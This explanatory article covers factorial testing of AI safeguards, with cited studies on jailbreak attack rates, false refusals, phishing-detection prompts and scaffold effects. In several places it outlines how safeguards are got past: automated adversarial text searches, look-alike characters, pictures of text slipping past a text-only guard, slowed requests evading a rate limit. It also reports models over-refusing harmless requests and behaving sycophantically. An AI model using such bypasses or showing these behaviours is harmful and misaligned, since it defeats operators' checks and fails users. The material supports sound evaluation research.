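# Factorial evaluation of AI safety mitigations across deployment configurations

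## What is being tested when an AI safeguard is evaluated?

Factorial evaluation tests how well a safeguard works across the settings in which people run an AI system. The evaluator switches the safeguard on and off under several combinations of other choices, such as the model, its instructions and the tools it can use, and compares the outcomes. The method comes from agricultural statistics. Researchers have only recently applied it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, and they still test most safeguards in one standard setup.

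A safeguard, or mitigation, is any measure meant to reduce harmful behaviour by an AI system. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, covers only technical measures that keep users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model. The broader definition also includes measures against harm that no user wanted, such as an automated assistant deleting the wrong files.

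### The kinds of safeguard

Safety training builds a tendency to refuse into the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Developers train the model on examples of good refusals, or reward it for answers that human or AI raters prefer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, warns that a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo this training, and that a reworded request can get past it.

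A system prompt is text that the operator places before every conversation. Adding an instruction to refuse medical dosage questions takes a minute and doesn't change the model's weights.

Classifiers are separate from the model. An input classifier checks the user's message before the model answers, an output classifier checks the answer before the user sees it, and either can block the exchange. Many classifiers are language models themselves. A probe is a simple classifier that takes less compute and works on the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while producing an answer. Most classifiers have a threshold, and a stricter threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones.

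Tool restrictions limit what a system can do, whatever text it produces. They matter most for agents, which work through a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a code runner. An operator can confine an agent to a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), give it read-only access to a database, or require a person to approve each payment. The remaining safeguards monitor the system through logs, automatic flags and human reviewers. Reviewers often find a problem only after it has happened, and then suspend an account or repair a filter.

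Developers rarely rely on a single safeguard. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes defence-in-depth, in which safeguards from training, deployment and later monitoring limit the damage when any one of them fails. A test of one safeguard therefore usually happens while several others are active, whether or not the evaluator lists them.

### The deployment configuration

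A retailer might run a shopping assistant on its website using a particular version of a language model, which it rents. The system prompt restricts the conversation to orders and returns. Software around the model, called a scaffold, splits a complaint into steps, calls tools and feeds the results back to the model. The tools are an order search and a refund function. The company that hosts the model may store its weights at lower numerical precision (quantisation), which saves memory and can alter the answers. Sampling settings must also be chosen. Temperature, for example, controls how randomly the model picks each word. The active safeguards are the model's own safety training, a classifier on incoming messages and a cap on refunds.

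Together, these choices make up the deployment configuration, and none of them stays the same for long. Within half a year the retailer may have replaced the model, added a tool for changing delivery addresses and moved to a cheaper host, while still relying on a test of the classifier done before those changes.

Official guidance already recommends recording many of these details. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), advises evaluators to document the model version, the provider and any known serving details, the sampling settings, the reasoning effort (how much intermediate work the model does before answering) and whether safeguards were on or off. The network, which brings together nine countries and the European Union, warns that two providers can serve the same model with materially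 different capabilities. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) goes further, recommending that people who build scaffolds evaluate the model, prompt and scaffold as a single combination.

### How a typical test runs

The usual safeguard test uses a fixed set of prompts, a fixed configuration and a judge that scores the outputs. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) ran a thorough test of this kind in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*. Their main target was Vicuna-7B, an older open model with weak safety training, which they chose so that the safeguards would fail often enough to study. They tested seven safeguards one at a time on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, along with 100 harmless requests on matching themes.

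The strongest attack tested was an automated search. It surrounded each harmful request with ordinary-looking sentences, kept the surrounding text that made the model most likely to begin its response by complying, recombined it, and repeated this for 30 rounds. A separate language model then graded each final response against a rubric. Three independent runs gave 300 attempts per safeguard.

Two numbers come out of such a test. The attack success rate is the share of adversarial attempts that obtain the harmful outcome. The false refusal rate is the share of legitimate requests that the system refuses or blocks. For four of the conditions that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested, they were:

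| Safeguard | Attack success rate | False refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 8% |
| System prompt urging refusal | 75% | 39% |
| Vote over altered copies of the prompt | 65% | 20% |
| Guard model (a classifier) | 3% | 26% |

The system prompt gave no protection against this attack and made the model refuse almost five times as many harmless requests. The extra point of attack success is not evidence that the prompt helped attackers, because searches against a safeguard started from prompts that had already been through the search on the bare model, and so had more time to succeed. The guard model stopped nearly every attack but raised the false refusal rate by 18 percentage points.

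The judge is a weak spot in this procedure. When Alotaibi and Ahmed sent identical text to their judge twice, the verdict flipped in 4.7% of pairs. The judge also declined to grade 240 of 8,003 responses, mostly ones where the attack had worked. Counting those as failed attacks would have lowered the attack success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for most of the safeguards. Errors of that size could not produce the gap between 74% and 3%, but they could easily change the ranking of two safeguards a few points apart. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to check automated judges against human judgements on a representative sample.

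Even a fixed configuration can give different responses to the same prompt. Alotaibi and Ahmed re-ran 700 prompts with random sampling turned off, and 6.3% of the responses changed, because the way a computer groups prompts into batches can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks. Repeated runs are the only way to tell this noise from a real effect.

There is no settled standard protocol for evaluating AI safeguards. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from NIST, the US standards agency, described consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge", and the international network's guide does not cover safeguard testing.

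### Why one rate is not enough

A system that refuses every request, as some real models do, has an attack success rate of zero. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) therefore argues that any reduction in attack success should be read together with any increase in false refusals.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, disguised requests by swapping ordinary letters for look-alike characters, a known way to get past safety training. Llama-3.1-8B refused 99% of both the harmful and the harmless disguised requests, although it had refused only 10% of the harmless ones in plain text. Qwen2.5-7B refused 91% of the disguised harmful requests and 30% of the disguised harmless ones. A benchmark of only harmful prompts would rank Llama eight points ahead, even though Llama no longer distinguished harmful from harmless requests on this input. Blanket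 refusal may be acceptable here, since few honest users write in look-alike characters, but the refusal rate on harmful requests alone cannot show whether a model refuses selectively or indiscriminately.

The two rates also tend to move together across models. *SSP-Bench* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.836 between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless borderline ones. The Qwen 3.5 models scored 98–99% on safety but answered only 78–84% of the harmless prompts. For agents, safeguards can leave legitimate tasks unfinished. In a small pilot in *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), a sandbox prevented every observed attack effect but also blocked both legitimate file uploads, and 6 of 8 ordinary runs succeeded, compared with 8 of 8 without the sandbox. Eight runs is very few, but the cause of the failures is clear, since the tasks required the uploads that the sandbox blocked.

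A false refusal rate needs its own baseline, measured with the safeguard off. In one experiment in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, the model RWKV-6 refused 32% of harmless but edgy prompts both with and without a new safeguard, so the safeguard did not raise the rate. The rate also depends heavily on which harmless prompts the evaluator picks. The system prompt that caused 39% false refusals on the matched requests in Alotaibi and Ahmed's test caused 86% on a sample from OR-Bench, a benchmark built to study over-refusal. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% for a set of Anthropic classifiers, measured on the company's real traffic. Comparing that figure with the 86% would be meaningless, because very little everyday traffic comes near a dangerous subject.

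Some developers publish both how well a safeguard blocks attacks and how often it causes refusals of harmless queries. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat safety measures) from 86% to 4.4%, while adding 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on harmless queries.

### Factors, cells and interactions

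The comparisons so far have been between one configuration with a safeguard and the same configuration without it. Some terms from experimental statistics are useful for asking whether the result would be the same in other configurations. A factor is something the experimenter varies, a level is one of its values, and a cell is one combination of levels.

Suppose a company tests a filter in two products built on the same model, a plain chat window and an agent that uses tools. There are two factors, the filter (off or on) and the product (chat or agent), which makes four cells. These figures are invented:

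| Share of harmful requests completed (invented data) | Filter off | Filter on | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 20% | 2% | 18 points |
| Tool-using agent | 20% | 12% | 8 points |

The right-hand column holds the simple effects of the filter. A simple effect is the effect of one factor at a stated level of the others: the filter removes 18 percentage points of harm in chat and 8 in the agent. The main effect is the average of the simple effects, (18 + 8) / 2 = 13 points. The interaction is the amount by which the effect of one factor changes with the level of another, so here it is 18 − 8 = 10 points. (Some textbooks halve that difference.)

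Neither product has a 13-point reduction. A company that advertised this main effect would understate its filter's effect in chat and overstate it in the agent, where the mistake could hurt someone. The average also depends on how much weight each product gets. If nine in ten requests came through chat, the average reduction over all requests would be 17 points, which would barely reflect the agent's 8.

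The effect of switching products also depends on the filter. Moving from chat to the agent doesn't change the harm rate when the filter is off, but adds 10 points when it is on. An engineer who compared the two products before installing the filter would have found them equally safe and might have seen no reason to test the filter in both. Changing one factor at a time from the unfiltered chat window would never test the configuration that matters, the agent with the filter on.

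### A shifted baseline or a changed effect

Safety can differ between deployments even when the safeguard's effect is the same in all of them. People who worry about testing in a single setup often fail to distinguish differences in safety from differences in the safeguard's effect.

Suppose the unfiltered agent completed 30% of harmful requests instead of 20%, with the other three invented figures unchanged. The filter would then reduce the rate by 18 percentage points in both chat (20% to 2%) and the agent (30% to 12%). The agent would be the riskier product, but there would be no interaction on this scale. Someone who tested only the finished products, with the filter on, would see 2% and 12% in both cases and could not tell a weak filter from a risky agent.

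The remedy also depends on the cause. If the agent behaves harmfully more often even without the filter, the company has reason to look at the agent's tools or training. If the filter works less well in the agent, perhaps because harmful instructions arrive through a web page it never checks, the filter needs repair. To distinguish these causes, the evaluator has to test each deployment with and without the filter.

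Whether a safeguard's effect changes between configurations also depends on the unit of measurement. In the second story, the filter removes 90% of the harm in chat and 60% in the agent, so its effect does change on a relative scale. Absolute and relative scales are both valid, but a claim that a safeguard "works equally well" in two places is incomplete without a unit.

In real data, the baseline and the effect often change together. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested their system prompt urging refusal on three kinds of input, which can be treated as three levels of a factor. On plain harmful requests, the prompt lowered attack success from 7% to 3%. On requests ending in a fixed adversarial string, it lowered the rate from 32% to 13%. Against the automated search, the rate stayed at about 75%. A test using only the fixed string would have found a 19-point benefit but not shown that the benefit depended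 on the kind of input.

False refusals can depend on the configuration in the same way. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) found that over-refusal under two defences, PriorityGoal and Self-Reminder, varied widely between models. The paper counts both partial and full refusals of safe prompts as over-refusal.

Leaving out the run without the safeguard can also credit the safeguard with refusals that came from the model. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) put a text-only guard in front of a model and sent 100 harmful requests as pictures of text. The guarded system refused 91 of them, but all 91 refusals came from the model's own safety training, because the guard never received the pictures. Counting the guard's stock refusal messages is enough to reveal this. But if the guard had blocked 30 requests that the model would have refused anyway, the count would show 30 blocks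 even though the guard had made no difference.

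## Why can testing one factor at a time mislead?

One-factor-at-a-time testing changes a single factor from a fixed baseline, then restores it before changing the next. Each comparison is easy to interpret because only one factor differs between the two configurations. But adding the results together can mislead, because two changes that each help alone can interfere with each other.

### A two-by-two experiment on phishing

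Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, tested language models as email agents. The agent read an incoming email and decided, with no human involved, whether to follow its link or block the email. Recall is the share of phishing emails that the agent blocked.

In one experiment, Litvak varied two pieces of text. The system prompt gave the agent its standing role, and the user prompt came with each email and asked for a decision. Each was either neutral or security-oriented, which makes four cells. Two Google models ran in all four, with these results for recall:

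| Which prompts were security-oriented | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 52.8% | 45.1% |
| Only the user prompt | 67.4% | 71.1% |
| Only the system prompt | 98.5% | 97.8% |
| Both | 85.7% | 93.1% |

Gemini 3 Flash has a recall of 52.8% in the neutral cell. Changing only the user prompt raises recall by 14.6 percentage points, and changing only the system prompt raises it by 45.7. A one-at-a-time test would find both improvements but miss the conflict between them. Adding both gains to the baseline predicts an impossible recall of 113.1%, but recall with both prompts changed was 85.7%. The interaction is the difference, 85.7 − 113.1 = −27.4 points.

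Recall can't exceed 100%, but that limit explains only 13.1 of the 27.4 points by which recall fell short of the prediction, and it can't explain why recall dropped from 98.5% to 85.7%. An operator who installed both prompts because each had passed its own test would let through 14.3% of phishing emails instead of 1.5%, more than nine times as many.

The user prompt's main effect is only +0.9 points because it averages an increase of 14.6 under a neutral system prompt and a decrease of 12.8 under a security-oriented one. Someone who read only that average would conclude that the wording of the user prompt barely matters. Litvak divides the system prompt's main effect, +32.0 points, by the user prompt's and gets a ratio of about 35.6, which is that large mainly because the two user-prompt effects nearly cancel. Their average size, ignoring sign, is 13.7 points, and the system prompt's effect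 is a little over twice that. Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the same pattern, with user-prompt effects of +26.0 and −4.7 and an interaction of −30.7.

Litvak gives no sample size or margin of error for these cells. Even with only 100 emails per cell, the standard error of the interaction (the typical size of its chance error) would be about 8 points, so −27.4 would be hard to attribute to chance. The 4.7-point drop on Gemini 2.5 Flash is less certain, because at that sample size it would be less than two standard errors from zero.

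The lack of false positive rates (the share of legitimate emails blocked in each cell) is a bigger problem. The security-oriented system prompt may have reached 98.5% partly by making the model block almost anything. If the second prompt made the model more selective, the configuration with 85.7% could be better overall.

### Eleven models and ten prompts

The two-by-two experiment was a small part of the study. The main benchmark crossed 11 models with 10 prompt strategies and tested each combination on 2,000 synthetic emails, half of them phishing, for 220,000 decisions in total. Averaged over the models, the share of phishing emails that got through ranged from 7% to 55% across six general-purpose prompts. For GPT-4o-mini alone, it ranged from under 1% to 97%. The most cautious prompt, which let through the 7%, also blocked 57% of legitimate emails.

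The models also responded differently to the prompts. This is an interaction, which a wide spread alone doesn't establish, because every model could have responded in the same way. Litvak took one prompt and added permission to block emails that passed its main check but looked suspicious for other reasons. The addition raised the false positive rate by 2.6 points on Gemini 2.5 Flash and by 65.0 points on Claude Haiku 4.5. A team that had tested it only on the Gemini model would have thought it barely increased false positives.

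Another prompt had the model base its decision mainly on one feature of the email. GPT-4o-mini's recall rose to 93.7%, from an average of 32.8% under the six general prompts, while Claude Haiku's fell from 94.6% to 75.4%. Litvak interprets the fall as a capable detector focusing too narrowly. That may be right, but Haiku's high recall under the general prompts came with blocking 81.2% of legitimate emails. With the best of the specialised prompts, it caught 90.9% of phishing and blocked only 7.1% of legitimate emails, which most users would consider a large improvement.

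The best prompt depended on the attacker as well as the model, which testing from a single baseline could not have shown. Prompts that relied on one feature did well against ordinary phishing but lost up to half their recall when attackers had adapted to that feature. A minimal prompt without such an instruction did better on the adapted emails than on the ordinary ones. The benchmark's legitimate emails were also unusually uniform, and Litvak found much higher false positive rates for one of the specialised prompts on a more varied set.

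### Interactions depend on the scale

In an earlier example, a filter removed the same number of percentage points in two products but different shares of the harm. A filter can also remove the same share but different numbers of percentage points. Suppose that half of all attacks succeed against an unprotected system. Filter A lets through 20% of the attacks that reach it, filter B lets through 30%, and their mistakes are independent. Attack success is then 10% with A, 15% with B, and 50% × 0.2 × 0.3 = 3% with both.

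In percentage points, filter A removes 40 when B is off and only 12 when B is on, an interaction of 28 points. Yet A works equally well both times, stopping four-fifths of whatever reaches it. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplication turns into addition, the interaction disappears:

log 0.03 = log 0.5 + log 0.2 + log 0.3

Logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, uses a third scale, the logarithm of the odds. If the two filters had no interaction on that scale, 1.9% of attacks would succeed with both in place. The actual figure is 3%, so there is a small interaction, and the filters together block slightly fewer attacks than expected. The same four numbers give a large interaction, a small one or none, depending on the scale.

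The right scale depends on the decision. The log scale is the natural one for predicting what a stack of filters will do, provided that the filters fail independently, which real filters often don't. Percentage points are more useful for deciding whether filter A is worth the false refusals it causes, because they measure how many attacks it stops. If B is already running, A stops 12 more attacks in every hundred attempts, and that is the benefit to weigh, even though A still reduces the attack success rate by the same proportion as it would alone.

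Monotone rescaling, such as taking logarithms, cannot remove the interaction in the phishing experiment, because it changes the gaps between the numbers but not their order. Since 67.4 stays above 52.8 and 85.7 stays below 98.5, the user prompt helps in one case and hurts in the other on every such scale. Statisticians call this a qualitative or crossover interaction. This type has the most direct practical consequence because it changes whether an operator should use the safeguard at all, whereas other interactions change only how much it helps.

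### How agriculture came to cross its factors

The case for testing factors together comes from agricultural research. Ronald Fisher joined Rothamsted, an English agricultural research station, in 1919. Speed (1990), in *Introduction to "The Arrangement of Field Experiments" by R.A. Fisher*, describes a 1923 paper in which Fisher and his colleague Mackenzie analysed an experiment on crop varieties and manure. It included the first published analysis of variance table, which divides the variation in the results among the factors, their interaction and error. Fisher also tried a multiplicative model in that paper, so the question of which scale to use was present from the start.

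Fisher (1926) then set out the general principles in *The arrangement of field experiments*, published in the journal of the Ministry of Agriculture. He recommended factorial designs, which he called "complex" experiments, and rejected the common advice to ask Nature only one question at a time. Speed notes that Fisher couldn't at that point have pointed to a single successful experiment designed and analysed on these principles. By 1935 many national agricultural research organisations were using them.

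*The design and analysis of factorial experiments* (Yates, 1937) is a manual for researchers who already accepted the idea of factorial experiments but had trouble laying out the designs. Yates described two benefits of these experiments: the same data measure the response to each factor and how changing one factor alters the response to the others.

A later experiment at SKF, a bearing manufacturer, shows how large the second benefit can be. The engineers planned eight runs to compare two designs of the cage that holds the balls. Christer Hellstrand, a statistician, showed them how to vary two more factors in the same eight runs without making the cage comparison less precise. The cage made little difference. Changing only the heat treatment raised average bearing life from 18 to 21 units, and changing only the curvature of the outer ring raised it to 23, but changing both raised it to 106.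 Engineers who tested the two changes separately would probably have dropped both.

Speed warns that Fisher's methods estimate the error within one experiment, but crop yields often vary much more from year to year and place to place, and year and place can also interact. Outside farming too, a factorial experiment can reveal interactions only among the factors it includes.

### The precision argument

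Fisher's other argument was that factorial designs use runs more efficiently, and a short derivation shows why. Suppose there are k factors with two levels each and N independent runs in total. Let σ² be the variance of a single run's outcome, which measures how much it varies by chance.

One-at-a-time testing needs k + 1 configurations, the baseline and one variant for each factor. If they share the budget equally, each gets N/(k + 1) runs, and the average outcome in each has variance (k + 1)σ²/N. An effect is the difference between two of these averages. The variances of independent averages add, so:

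variance of an effect, one at a time = 2(k + 1)σ²/N

In a balanced factorial, each factor is at one level in half of the runs and at the other level in the remaining half. A main effect is the difference between two averages of N/2 runs, each with variance 2σ²/N:

variance of a main effect, factorial = 4σ²/N

The second formula doesn't depend on the number of factors, because every run in the factorial helps to estimate every main effect. A one-at-a-time test uses only two of its k + 1 configurations for each effect. The first variance is (k + 1)/2 times the second, so the two methods are equally precise with one factor, but with seven factors one-at-a-time testing needs four times as many runs for the same precision.

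Suppose a lab tests seven two-level factors with 1,600 attack attempts, about 20% of which succeed. The variance σ² of this yes-or-no outcome is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The standard error of an effect is 4 percentage points with one-at-a-time testing and 2 with a factorial. A true effect of 5 points would therefore be hard to distinguish from noise with one-at-a-time testing but fairly clear with a factorial.

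Splitting the runs equally slightly understates how precise the one-at-a-time method can be, because every comparison uses the baseline. Giving the baseline √k times as many runs as each variant lowers the variance to (1 + √k)²σ²/N. With seven factors, that is about 13.3σ²/N instead of 16σ²/N, which is still more than three times the factorial design's variance.

At the Third Berkeley Symposium in the 1950s, the statistician Cuthbert Daniel pointed out that an experimenter who would use 64 runs to test one factor, half at each level, can use a factorial instead with "no loss in precision, but a great gain in generality". However, a full factorial with seven two-level factors requires building 128 configurations. Reduced designs can keep the precision with far fewer configurations, but they mix some effects together.

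The two formulas are also not directly comparable when factors interact, because they apply to estimates of different quantities. One-at-a-time testing estimates a simple effect at the baseline, while the factorial formula is for a main effect. For the user prompt on Gemini 3 Flash, the simple effect was +14.6 points and the main effect was +0.9 points. A more precise estimate of the main effect is little use to someone who needs the simple effect.

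If a company will only run the baseline configuration with one change, one-at-a-time testing is the more precise method. A two-factor factorial puts N/4 runs in each cell, so it estimates a simple effect (the effect of one change from baseline) with variance 8σ²/N, compared with 6σ²/N for one-at-a-time testing. With seven factors in a full factorial, the variance would be 16 times that of the one-at-a-time test, unless the analyst assumes that most interactions are negligible and uses data from other cells. The factorial saves runs when the goal is to estimate effects averaged over the other factors' settings, but estimating interactions takes much more data.

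### When changing one factor at a time works better

The best case for one-at-a-time testing is as a way to search for good settings. In 1947 the economist Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage suggested it was useful for optimisation but gave no criteria for when to use it. In 1973 Daniel, who had earlier recommended factorials, proposed using it only for effects at least four times the standard deviation of the experimental error. Frey, Engelhardt and Greitzer (2003), in *A role for "one-factor-at-a-time" experimentation in parameter design*, recount this history and note that nobody had validated Daniel's rule.

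Frey and colleagues studied an adaptive version of one-factor-at-a-time testing, in which the experimenter changes one factor, keeps the change if the result improves, reverses it otherwise, and then moves on to the next factor. They compared this with using an orthogonal array, a small balanced subset of a factorial, to estimate main effects and pick the better level of each factor. They simulated both methods, with equal numbers of runs, on 66 outcomes from 27 published full factorial experiments in engineering. Since the full data were available, they knew the best possible result in every case.

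The figures below are the average share of the possible improvement that each method achieved. "High error" means that random error varied as much as the factor effects did.

| Interactions' share of the factor effects | No error: adaptive | No error: array | High error: adaptive | High error: array |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 100% | 99% | 69% | 75% |
| 10–25% | 96% | 90% | 64% | 70% |
| 25–50% | 86% | 67% | 56% | 50% |
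| Over 50% | 80% | 39% | 59% | 35% |

Frey and colleagues conclude that the adaptive method tends to outperform the array when error is below about a quarter of the factor effects, or when interactions make up more than a quarter of them. They suggest that the adaptive method benefits from interactions, even though it can't measure them, because it always compares real configurations near its current best. Choosing levels with the array relies on estimates of main effects, which interactions distort in such a small design.

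These results do not show that the method beats a full factorial, which would test every combination. The original experiments had six factors or fewer, and where they had no repeated runs, the analysis counted any noise as interaction. Adapting to earlier results may also matter more than changing one factor at a time. *A Comparison of Maximum-Seeking Methods* reports that two methods that used earlier results to choose the next run both beat two that fixed all their runs in advance, a factorial and a random search. The better of the two adaptive methods was steepest ascent, which can change several factors at once.

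*Full Screening* (Bettonvil, 2010) identifies another case that favours one-at-a-time testing. If no effect or interaction is negative, a variant of the method is extremely efficient, even with every interaction in the model. The phishing experiment does not meet this condition because its interaction is −27.4 points.

In that experiment, the adaptive method's result depends on the order of the changes. A tester starts with both prompts neutral on Gemini 3 Flash. If the tester changes the system prompt first, recall rises to 98.5%. Changing the user prompt then lowers recall, so the tester reverses that change and ends at the best of the four cells. If the tester changes the user prompt first, recall rises to 67.4%, and changing the system prompt raises it to 85.7%. The tester keeps both changes because each raised recall, and stops there. Rechecking the user prompt would fix the mistake,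 but the tester would then have run all four cells.

The adaptive method is a reasonable choice for a team tuning a single product with low noise. Safeguard evaluation, however, usually aims to predict what will happen after someone changes the model or adds a tool. With seven two-level factors, one pass of the adaptive method tests 8 of the 128 combinations. It may find a good configuration among them, but it won't detect a bad one that it didn't test.

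### A current defence test

Current safeguard studies still use one-at-a-time designs, sometimes knowingly. Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, set out to attribute protection to particular defences, using risk categories from OWASP, a software security organisation that publishes a list of the ten main risks for language model applications. The study built four simple test servers that imitated such applications:

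- one with no defences;
- one with a filter that refused requests containing known attack phrases;
- one with budget controls, which capped the length of answers, restricted the choice of model and limited the rate of requests;
- one with the filter, the budget controls, a login requirement for tools and a scrubber for leaked credentials.

An automated scanner sent a fixed set of 17 probes in several variations. It counted 40 vulnerable responses on the undefended server, 25 with the filter, 6 with the budget controls and none with all defenses on. Ten repetitions gave identical counts, as expected from servers with fixed responses.

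The fourth server has two defences besides the filter and the budget controls, so the four servers are not a two-by-two experiment on those two factors. The filter removed 15 findings and the budget controls removed 34, so adding the reductions predicts 40 − 15 − 34 = −9 findings on the fourth server. Comparing that prediction with the observed zero can't measure an interaction, because one of the extra defences, the login requirement, may have closed the last six findings, all of which concerned unprotected tools. Maiorano acknowledges that the design cannot separate interactions from additive effects and that doing so would take a full factorial. The paper's example of an interaction is a rate limit that makes the filter more effective by slowing attackers who keep rewording their requests.

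The results already contain a hidden interaction between the budget controls and the speed of the test. On the third server, the rate limit suppressed all the findings on jailbreaks, leaked system prompts and sensitive information, although the budget controls did not analyze the meaning of requests. The scanner had sent its probes too fast, so the server rejected all but the first few. In a separate test with 60 attack templates, the same server blocked almost all the requests at full speed and none once Maiorano slowed them to below the limit, so it would not have stopped an attacker who sent requests slowly.

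A fifth server put a real model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, behind the full set of defences. It blocked 10% of the original attacks and 2% of reworded ones, the same rates as the filter alone. Because the study never ran the model without the filter, Maiorano rightly doesn't call the model's safety training weak, although the matching rates could mean that it added nothing. The main comparison also lacked the one configuration that would have completed the two-by-two design, a server with only the filter and the budget controls.

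## How much do safety results change with the deployment?

How much safety results change depends on which part of the deployment changes. In crossed experiments so far, storing a model at lower precision or serving it in batches usually made little difference to its average safety. Splitting a question among several model calls raised or lowered some models' scores by more than 15 percentage points. One defence stopped most attacks by a single compromised agent but had no measurable effect on two agents working together. Some other large differences came from how researchers scored the answers.

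Most of these experiments changed the deployment without switching a safeguard on and off. They can show that baseline safety results differ between deployments, but not whether a safeguard works better in one deployment than in another.

### Six models in four configurations

David Gringras of Harvard University ran the most detailed of these experiments, *Safety Under Scaffolding*. The six models, all in their February 2026 versions, were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2. Each one answered the same questions in four configurations:

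- direct, with a single call to the model;
- ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools, for up to five rounds;
- critic, in which a second call to the same model reviews the answer for unsafe, biased or false content, and the model may then revise it once;
- map-reduce, in which the model splits the question into sub-questions, separate "worker" calls answer them, and a final call combines the answers.

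The questions came from four benchmarks. BBQ (800 questions) tests for social bias, TruthfulQA (817) tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and a sycophancy set (500) tests whether they agree with whatever opinion the user expresses. The last 500 prompts, from XSTest and OR-Bench, test whether models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. The models produced 62,808 outputs. Gringras excluded 2,696, mostly because a provider had answered Gemini's sycophancy questions with an older model, and analysed the other 60,112.

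Gringras publicly registered the hypotheses and main analysis before collecting data, which leaves less room to pick a convenient analysis afterwards. Gringras added the sycophancy set in a later addendum because the original questions turned out to test factual knowledge.

The plan also included equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out any difference larger than a margin fixed in advance. Failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none, since a small or noisy experiment will often miss a real one. Gringras set the margin at 2 percentage points, so a scaffold passed only if the whole 90% confidence interval for its effect lay between −2 and +2.

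| Configuration | Safe responses | Change from direct, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 75.9% | |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 (−1.2 to −0.2) |
| Critic | 75.0% | −0.8 (−1.5 to −0.2) |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 (−8.1 to −6.4) |

ReAct and the critic both passed the equivalence test on average across the benchmarks, but only 4 of the 12 combinations of scaffold and benchmark passed on their own. The critic's average change was small, at −0.8 points, because its gains and losses nearly cancelled. It lowered the BBQ score by 7.6 points, raised TruthfulQA by 4.1 and sycophancy resistance by 2.1, and left the refusal benchmark almost unchanged. A different mix of questions would have given a different average, so the −0.8 is little help to someone whose product mostly answers one kind of question.

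### What map-reduce removes from a question

The map-reduce scaffold lowered the average score on TruthfulQA by 19 points and on BBQ by 8, while the refusal benchmark improved by nearly 7. TruthfulQA and BBQ are multiple-choice tests, and the scaffold usually dropped the answer choices when it split up a question.

A BBQ question might offer the options "Robert", "Margaret" and "not answerable". A worker that receives only a sub-question about which of them did something isn't told that "not answerable" is an option, and may name one of the two. The final call receives the original question with all its options, but also the workers' answers. Gringras traced 150 questions through the scaffold. Lettered options appeared in 75 of the 150 original questions, but in none of the first worker's inputs, 3 of the second worker's 148 inputs and 5 of the third worker's 125. Words from the system prompt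 did reach every worker.

Gringras measured the effect of the missing options by giving them back to the workers and rerunning 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions on five models. The first three numeric columns show the number of safe answers out of 200.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
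| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

The missing options account for nearly all of Opus's loss and apparently none of Llama's. These shares are imprecise (GPT-5.2's 95% interval runs from 4% to 67%), and the new worker prompts also included an instruction to consider the options, which may have helped by itself. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, Gringras's blog post about the first version of the study, concluded that "The scaffold finding was actually a format finding." The later figures support that conclusion for Opus, only partly for the other three models, and not for Llama.

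Few users attach lettered options to their questions, so this exact loss wouldn't occur in most products. But a scaffold that drops answer options could also drop a restriction or warning the user included, and nobody would notice without inspecting what the workers receive.

### Opposite effects on two models

The average effect of map-reduce also conceals large differences between models. The figures are changes from direct, in percentage points:

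| Model | All benchmarks | Sycophancy resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | −15.5 | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −15.1 | −4.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | −6.9 | +3.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | −6.1 | +1.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +0.8 | not measured |
| Llama 4 | +0.9 | +18.8 |

Across the five models with sycophancy data, sycophancy resistance changed by an average of +0.4 points. Opus resisted the user's opinion on 49.0% of the questions when asked directly and on 32.2% under map-reduce, while Llama went from 11.0% to 29.8%. The model-by-scaffold interaction for this pair is 18.8 − (−16.8) = 35.6 points. If the answers were independent, its standard error would be about 4 points, so chance can't explain it, even though these are the two most extreme of the five models. Because the two models changed in opposite directions, this is a crossover interaction, which no change of scale can remove.

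The cause is less clear. In the sycophancy questions, users describe themselves before asking for an opinion, and the models sometimes copied the user's politics or values into the sub-questions. Opus did this on 50.4% of questions and Llama on 25.8%. Across all five models, 74.6% of answers were sycophantic when the model had copied these details and 60.3% when it hadn't. The copying could explain the pattern, but Gringras looked for this link only after seeing the results, and the questions that lead a model to mention the user's politics may invite sycophancy even without the copying.

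Llama's low starting point may also matter. It agrees with the user 89% of the time, so it has little room to get worse, and a scaffold that only made its answers more random would raise its score. Randomness is much less likely to explain Opus's fall from 49%.

### How a scaffold can explain only 0.5% of the variance

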